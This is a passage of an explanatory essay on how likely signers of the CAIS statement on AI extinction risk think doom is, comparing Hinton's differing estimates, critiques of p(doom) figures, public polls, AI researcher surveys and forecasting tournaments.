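Even if they had all answered the same question, the signers who publish a number would not be a random sample. More than 350 people had signed by the first day, and the table has 17 names. Podcast hosts invite guests with something striking to say about doom, and worried people have a reason to publicise a high figure. A climate scientist or retired diplomat who signed may never have been asked. Company heads have commercial reasons to stay vague, although Amodei hasn't done so. These biases may not cancel out, and readers can't tell from the table which is larger.

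### Hinton's two figures

Hinton shows how one person can honestly give two very different numbers. Before he signed, he would hardly give one. When a CBS interviewer asked him in March 2023 for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he laughed and said it was somewhere between 0% and 100%. He added only that it was "not inconceivable", according to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*.

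In June 2024, at a question-and-answer session with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Geoffrey Hinton said he thought the existential risk was above 50%, but that he doesn't usually say so because other people think it is lower. He said an estimate that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know" would be 10–20%.

The higher figure is his independent impression, based only on his own reasoning. For the lower one, he also counts the disagreement of informed colleagues as evidence that his reasoning may be wrong. As an invented example, suppose his own view is 55% and four colleagues he respects all say 5%. Weighting the five views equally gives 15%, in the middle of his published range.

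Averaging adjusted estimates can count the same doubts twice. If a pollster averages Hinton's adjusted 15% with the estimates of the same four colleagues, the result is 7%, because his number already reflects their doubts. Using his unadjusted 55% would give 15% again. But most people in the table haven't said whether their number is adjusted, so nobody can correct for this.

Hinton's adjusted estimate of 10–20% seems the better guide to whether he thinks doom is likely, since it is where he ends up after considering everything. By that measure, he doesn't think it is. His unadjusted estimate, above 50%, is still worth knowing, because if many experts move their estimates towards one another's, the published numbers could make them look less worried than they are. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes only the figure above 50%, while news reports usually give only the 10–20%.

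Hinton's time horizon has also shortened. In December 2024, The Guardian reported his 10–20% as the chance of extinction within three decades. In September 2026, he told the BBC's Newsnight that 10% was a reasonable estimate and that 1% would be silly. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), he also said he had once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. A 10% risk spread evenly over 30 years is about 0.35% a year, compared with about 1% a year over ten years, so his estimate could stay at 10% while the yearly danger he had in mind tripled.

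### Whether the numbers mean anything

Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", Axios reports. In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), the data journalist Amanda Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She notes that rain forecasts rest on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash rest on a century of flights, but AI has never caused an extinction. She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters of this risk "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. She adds that an average of many baseless numbers is still baseless.

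The economist Tim Harford makes a related complaint in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), where he compares these estimates with the methods of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. Tetlock makes forecasters commit to a measurable outcome and a deadline, then waits to see who was right, which doesn't work when the outcome is everyone's death. He is now involved in a project where AI forecasters also estimate the chance of smaller AI disasters, starting at a thousand deaths. People could observe those and learn something about the larger risks. The forecasters currently put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Harford also points out that people make predictions for many reasons besides informing decisions, such as making small talk or getting attention, and he doubts that swapping p(doom) figures is a good way to start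 a serious conversation about AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who think the danger is extreme, also dislike the practice of quoting a p(doom). Someone might give a high number because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe or because they think it can but won't, and the number doesn't show which. If listeners assume the first when most experts mean the second, the numbers could discourage people from trying to prevent a catastrophe.

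The critics are right that these figures aren't based on measurement, and 20% is no better established than 10%. But very low estimates aren't based on measurement either, so someone who rejects Hinton's 10% as groundless has no better grounds for 0.01%. Acting as though the risk were zero also relies on a guess.

Hinton defends giving a number on more modest grounds. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said that Hinton's 10–20% was "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything specific but pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. Used this way, the figure gives a rough size for the risk, ruling out both one in a million and near certainty, which words such as "serious" or "could" do not.

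Numbers also make disagreements visible. Aaronson and Hendrycks signed the same sentence, and without their figures nobody could tell that one of them thought doom forty times as likely as the other, even allowing for their different definitions. A signer's guess is decent evidence of what that signer believes, even if it is poor evidence about the future. It is weaker evidence when the signer holds it loosely, as Leike must with a range of 10–90%.

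### The signers who do think doom is likely

The popular belief is right about some signers, including the people most responsible for the statement. Hendrycks, whose organisation published it, was above 80% by the end of 2023. Krueger, who first proposed a one-sentence text, has said 75%. Duvenaud and Kokotajlo are also well above 50%. The physicist Max Tegmark gave more than 90% in April 2025, and Mowshowitz gave 70% that September. Mostaque's 50% falls just short of "likely". Most of these figures are for doom in a loose sense, so they suggest that the organisers expected a catastrophe, but they don't establish that each person thinks the death of all humans is likely.

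Hinton, Bengio and Amodei have given considered estimates of 10% to 25%, so they think a catastrophe will probably not happen. Axios pointed out that almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane or a drug. Fewer than one commercial flight in a million ends in a fatal crash, so a 10% risk is at least 100,000 times greater. *Sources for “You have no idea how terrified AI scientists actually are”* reproduces a remark to the ABC by Bengio, whose own estimate was 20%, that even a 0.1% chance of doom would worry him enough to devote the rest of his life to preventing it.

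## What surveys show about supporters of the statement and AI experts

The signers who publish a p(doom) are a small and unusual group. On 2 and 3 June 2023, days after the statement's release, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked American adults whether they agreed with it and how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Most agreed, but the most common estimate was around 1%.

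### Agreeing without expecting extinction

The 2,407 respondents came from Prolific, an online pool of survey-takers. Rethink Priorities adjusted their answers for age, sex, race, income, education, party and state to estimate what all US adults would say. An estimated 59% agreed with the statement, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. The average answer for the chance of extinction was 26%, but a minority of high answers pulled it up. The median was 15%, and an estimated 13% of adults would say exactly zero.

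Rethink Priorities' report doesn't include a cross-tabulation of how the statement's supporters answered the probability question, and none has turned up elsewhere. But the totals are enough to work out the minimum share of supporters who gave a low probability. Half of adults gave 15% or less, and 59% agreed with the statement. Even if the 41% who did not agree all gave 15% or less, at least 9% of adults must have agreed and also given 15% or less (59 + 50 − 100 = 9). That is about 15% of the statement's supporters.

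The true figure is probably well above 9%, because that minimum requires everyone who gave more than 15% to be a supporter. For each person who gave a higher estimate but didn't agree, one more supporter must be in the half with the lowest estimates. If 10% of adults were in that group of non-supporters, the figure would be 19%. If agreement were unrelated to people's estimates, it would be about 30%.

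Rethink Priorities' follow-up study, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, suggests that such people exist. Researchers asked 1,101 new respondents whether they agreed with the statement and why, then sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed. Of these, 36% said other problems mattered more, especially climate change, which was the most common reason. Another 21.6% said AI was not yet a threat, and one of them cited Siri's failure to take down text messages reliably. Someone could give either reason without having a low estimate for 2100.

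Only 23.4% of those who disagreed, or about 80 people, said that AI would not cause extinction. This is probably an undercount because the researchers counted only explicit remarks, so "AI is nothing to worry about" would not have qualified. The sample was also small and unweighted. Still, if the statement were a forecast, most of its opponents should have disputed the forecast, but about half brought up priorities or timing. Some objected to the comparison with the other two dangers ("It's not nuclear war bad"), an objection the headlines had encouraged.

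The percentages people give are also unreliable. When Rethink Priorities offered words instead of numbers in April, 66% of adults called extinction from AI "not at all likely" over the next ten years. The June question covered a much longer period, so both results can be right, but some people who typed 15% may have meant only that they weren't sure. If so, the June poll overstates how worried supporters are, and the real overlap is larger. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents in a newer poll warned of a "moderate" risk, but this doesn't tell us much about the odds because people can mean very different probabilities by that word.

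### The same sentence in front of other audiences

Three other groups have answered a question with the statement's exact wording, and their agreement varied widely.

| Group | Date | Respondents | Agreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US adults | June 2023 | 2,407 | 59% |
| US voters | July 2023 | 1,001 | 70% |
| Harvard undergraduates | April 2024 | 273 | about 40% |
| Audience at a Harvard book talk | March 2026 | 89 | 93% |

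The polling firm YouGov ran the July 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute. The undergraduate figure comes from *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), which also found that students who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree.

The book-talk audience is the most useful of these groups because the same people answered both questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who came to hear Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Before the talk, 83 of the 89 people agreed with the statement, and 38 of the 89 put the probability below 40%. Since only six people did not agree, at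 least 32 of the supporters, nearly two in five, must have thought the outcome unlikely.

The same audience's answers also show why the popular reading can seem natural. The median answer before the talk was in the 40–60% range, so many people who supported the statement did think a catastrophe was at least as likely as not. After the talk, the median rose to 60–80%, while agreement with the statement rose only from 93% to 96%. Agreement had little room to rise, but the statement had support both from people who expected a catastrophe and from people who didn't.

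Soares is an advocate who surveyed his own listeners, and a book-talk audience is far from a random sample. This matters a great deal for the median but less for the overlap, because an audience drawn to a book with that title should contain unusually few people who think doom is unlikely.

### What AI researchers said

The public's guesses are weak evidence of what experts think. The usual source for experts' views is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports a survey from the autumn of 2023. The researchers who responded numbered 2,778, or 15% of those contacted, and all had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. The survey asked about extinction in three ways, and each researcher who got the question saw only one version.

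| What might happen | Respondents | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second row has the higher median, even though losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction and so can't be more probable than all of them together. Perhaps a danger with a named cause is easier to imagine. The change of wording moved the median by five points, so there is little point in arguing over whether experts "really" say 5% or 10%. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which college graduates' answers about existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending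 on how they were asked. They expect that their own respondents, who have more quantitative training, may be less affected by how a question is asked.

None of these medians is close to "likely", and all three questions include disempowerment, which people could survive. With a mean of 16.2%, at most about 32% of respondents could have given 50% or more, even if everyone else had said zero. On a more general question about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task, only about one in ten gave at least a 25% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction.

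The medians don't show how many researchers were worried. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Someone with these views could sign the CAIS statement without contradiction. Seventy per cent of respondents also wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, though the survey defined it broadly enough to include work unrelated to extinction.

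Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey because he thought many of its questions took the perspective of an "AI-doomer", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics did the same, the published figures are too high. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the group tests different wordings for this sort of reason and has looked up demographic details of people who didn't respond. The demographic check is sensible, but it can't rule out that sceptics were more likely to decline, because two people with the same job and country can disagree completely about doom. Dietterich's complaint does, however, strengthen the case that most experts don't think doom is likely.

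In a smaller survey, some researchers said that catastrophic AI risks are generally overstated but that technical researchers should still be concerned about them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) reports answers from 111 people with a background in machine learning, about a tenth of those Field emailed. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. The exact percentages don't deserve much weight, because "catastrophic" could mean much less than extinction and Field recruited most of his safety researchers through a single fellowship. Still, a person can consistently think that others exaggerate a danger and want professionals to work on it, although the popular reading of the statement treats these views as opposites.

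### Newer surveys ask different questions

The 2023 survey is old for this field. Kestin and Soares point out that AI has since become good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted. But the survey is still the standard comparison. As late as November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared the answers of 241 AI models with those of the 1,321 researchers in the table's first row. That choice of benchmark suggests that little has replaced the survey, though the models' answers are not evidence of what the signers believe.

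Later surveys have mostly asked about something other than the odds of extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts from 37 countries estimated how severe various harms from AI would be over five years, which is a short period for judging those odds. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. That position is much stronger than the 2023 statement's and may well reflect rising estimates of extinction risk, but a researcher who put the risk at 5% could also favour a slowdown.

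One recent survey did find that experts think an AI disaster is likely, but it counted events far smaller than extinction. Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, asked its panel about the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a median estimate of 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate short-range predictions.

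People close to AI safety also give high estimates for worse outcomes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters who were roughly junior AI professionals. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, an outlook Epoch AI calls fairly common within the AI safety community. The result doesn't show how many of them gave more than a 50% chance.

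### How AI compares with nuclear war and pandemics

The statement lists AI alongside two other dangers, and the best evidence on whether forecasters expect those to end humanity comes from a tournament that ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The tournament brought together superforecasters and experts on the various risks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Participants read background material, argued in teams and then gave final estimates.

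| Outcome by 2100 | Median superforecaster |
| --- | --- |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction | 0.074% |
| Disease kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | about 1.8% |

The last row covers a lesser disaster, a pandemic that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Any pandemic that killed everyone in that time would also count, so a consistent forecaster must put the chance of extinction from a pandemic below 1.8%, and presumably far below. By these estimates, pandemics and nuclear war, the statement's two comparison cases, are both very unlikely to cause human extinction.

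The superforecasters thought AI was about five times more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The tournament's AI experts gave extinction from AI a higher probability, with a median of 3% and individual answers ranging from tiny fractions of 1% to near certainty. The "on par with nuclear war" headlines may therefore have understated how dangerous these forecasters thought AI was relative to nuclear weapons, and led many readers to overestimate the absolute danger they saw.

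*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up to the tournament, found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on questions that had already resolved and their views on long-term risk. The results therefore give no clear reason to prefer the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% to the experts' 3%. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were close to the experts in March 2026. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), they put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about three of those five percentage points.

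### The signers themselves

No survey of the signers has turned up, so their typical estimate is unknown.

Surveys of other groups give only a loose idea of how likely the signers think AI doom is. I expect their median to be above the 2023 researchers' median of 5%, because people who sign a public warning about extinction are presumably more worried than colleagues who don't, but it is much harder to say how far above. On nearly the same question, the people who came to hear Soares gave a median about ten times that of the AI researchers. The question's wording and the passage of time may explain some of the gap, but much of it probably comes from who chose to attend. The signers also chose to sign, but signing requires far less than accepting the argument of that book, and some signers may never have thought of a number. CAIS was in touch with them to verify their signatures, so it could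 presumably ask them.
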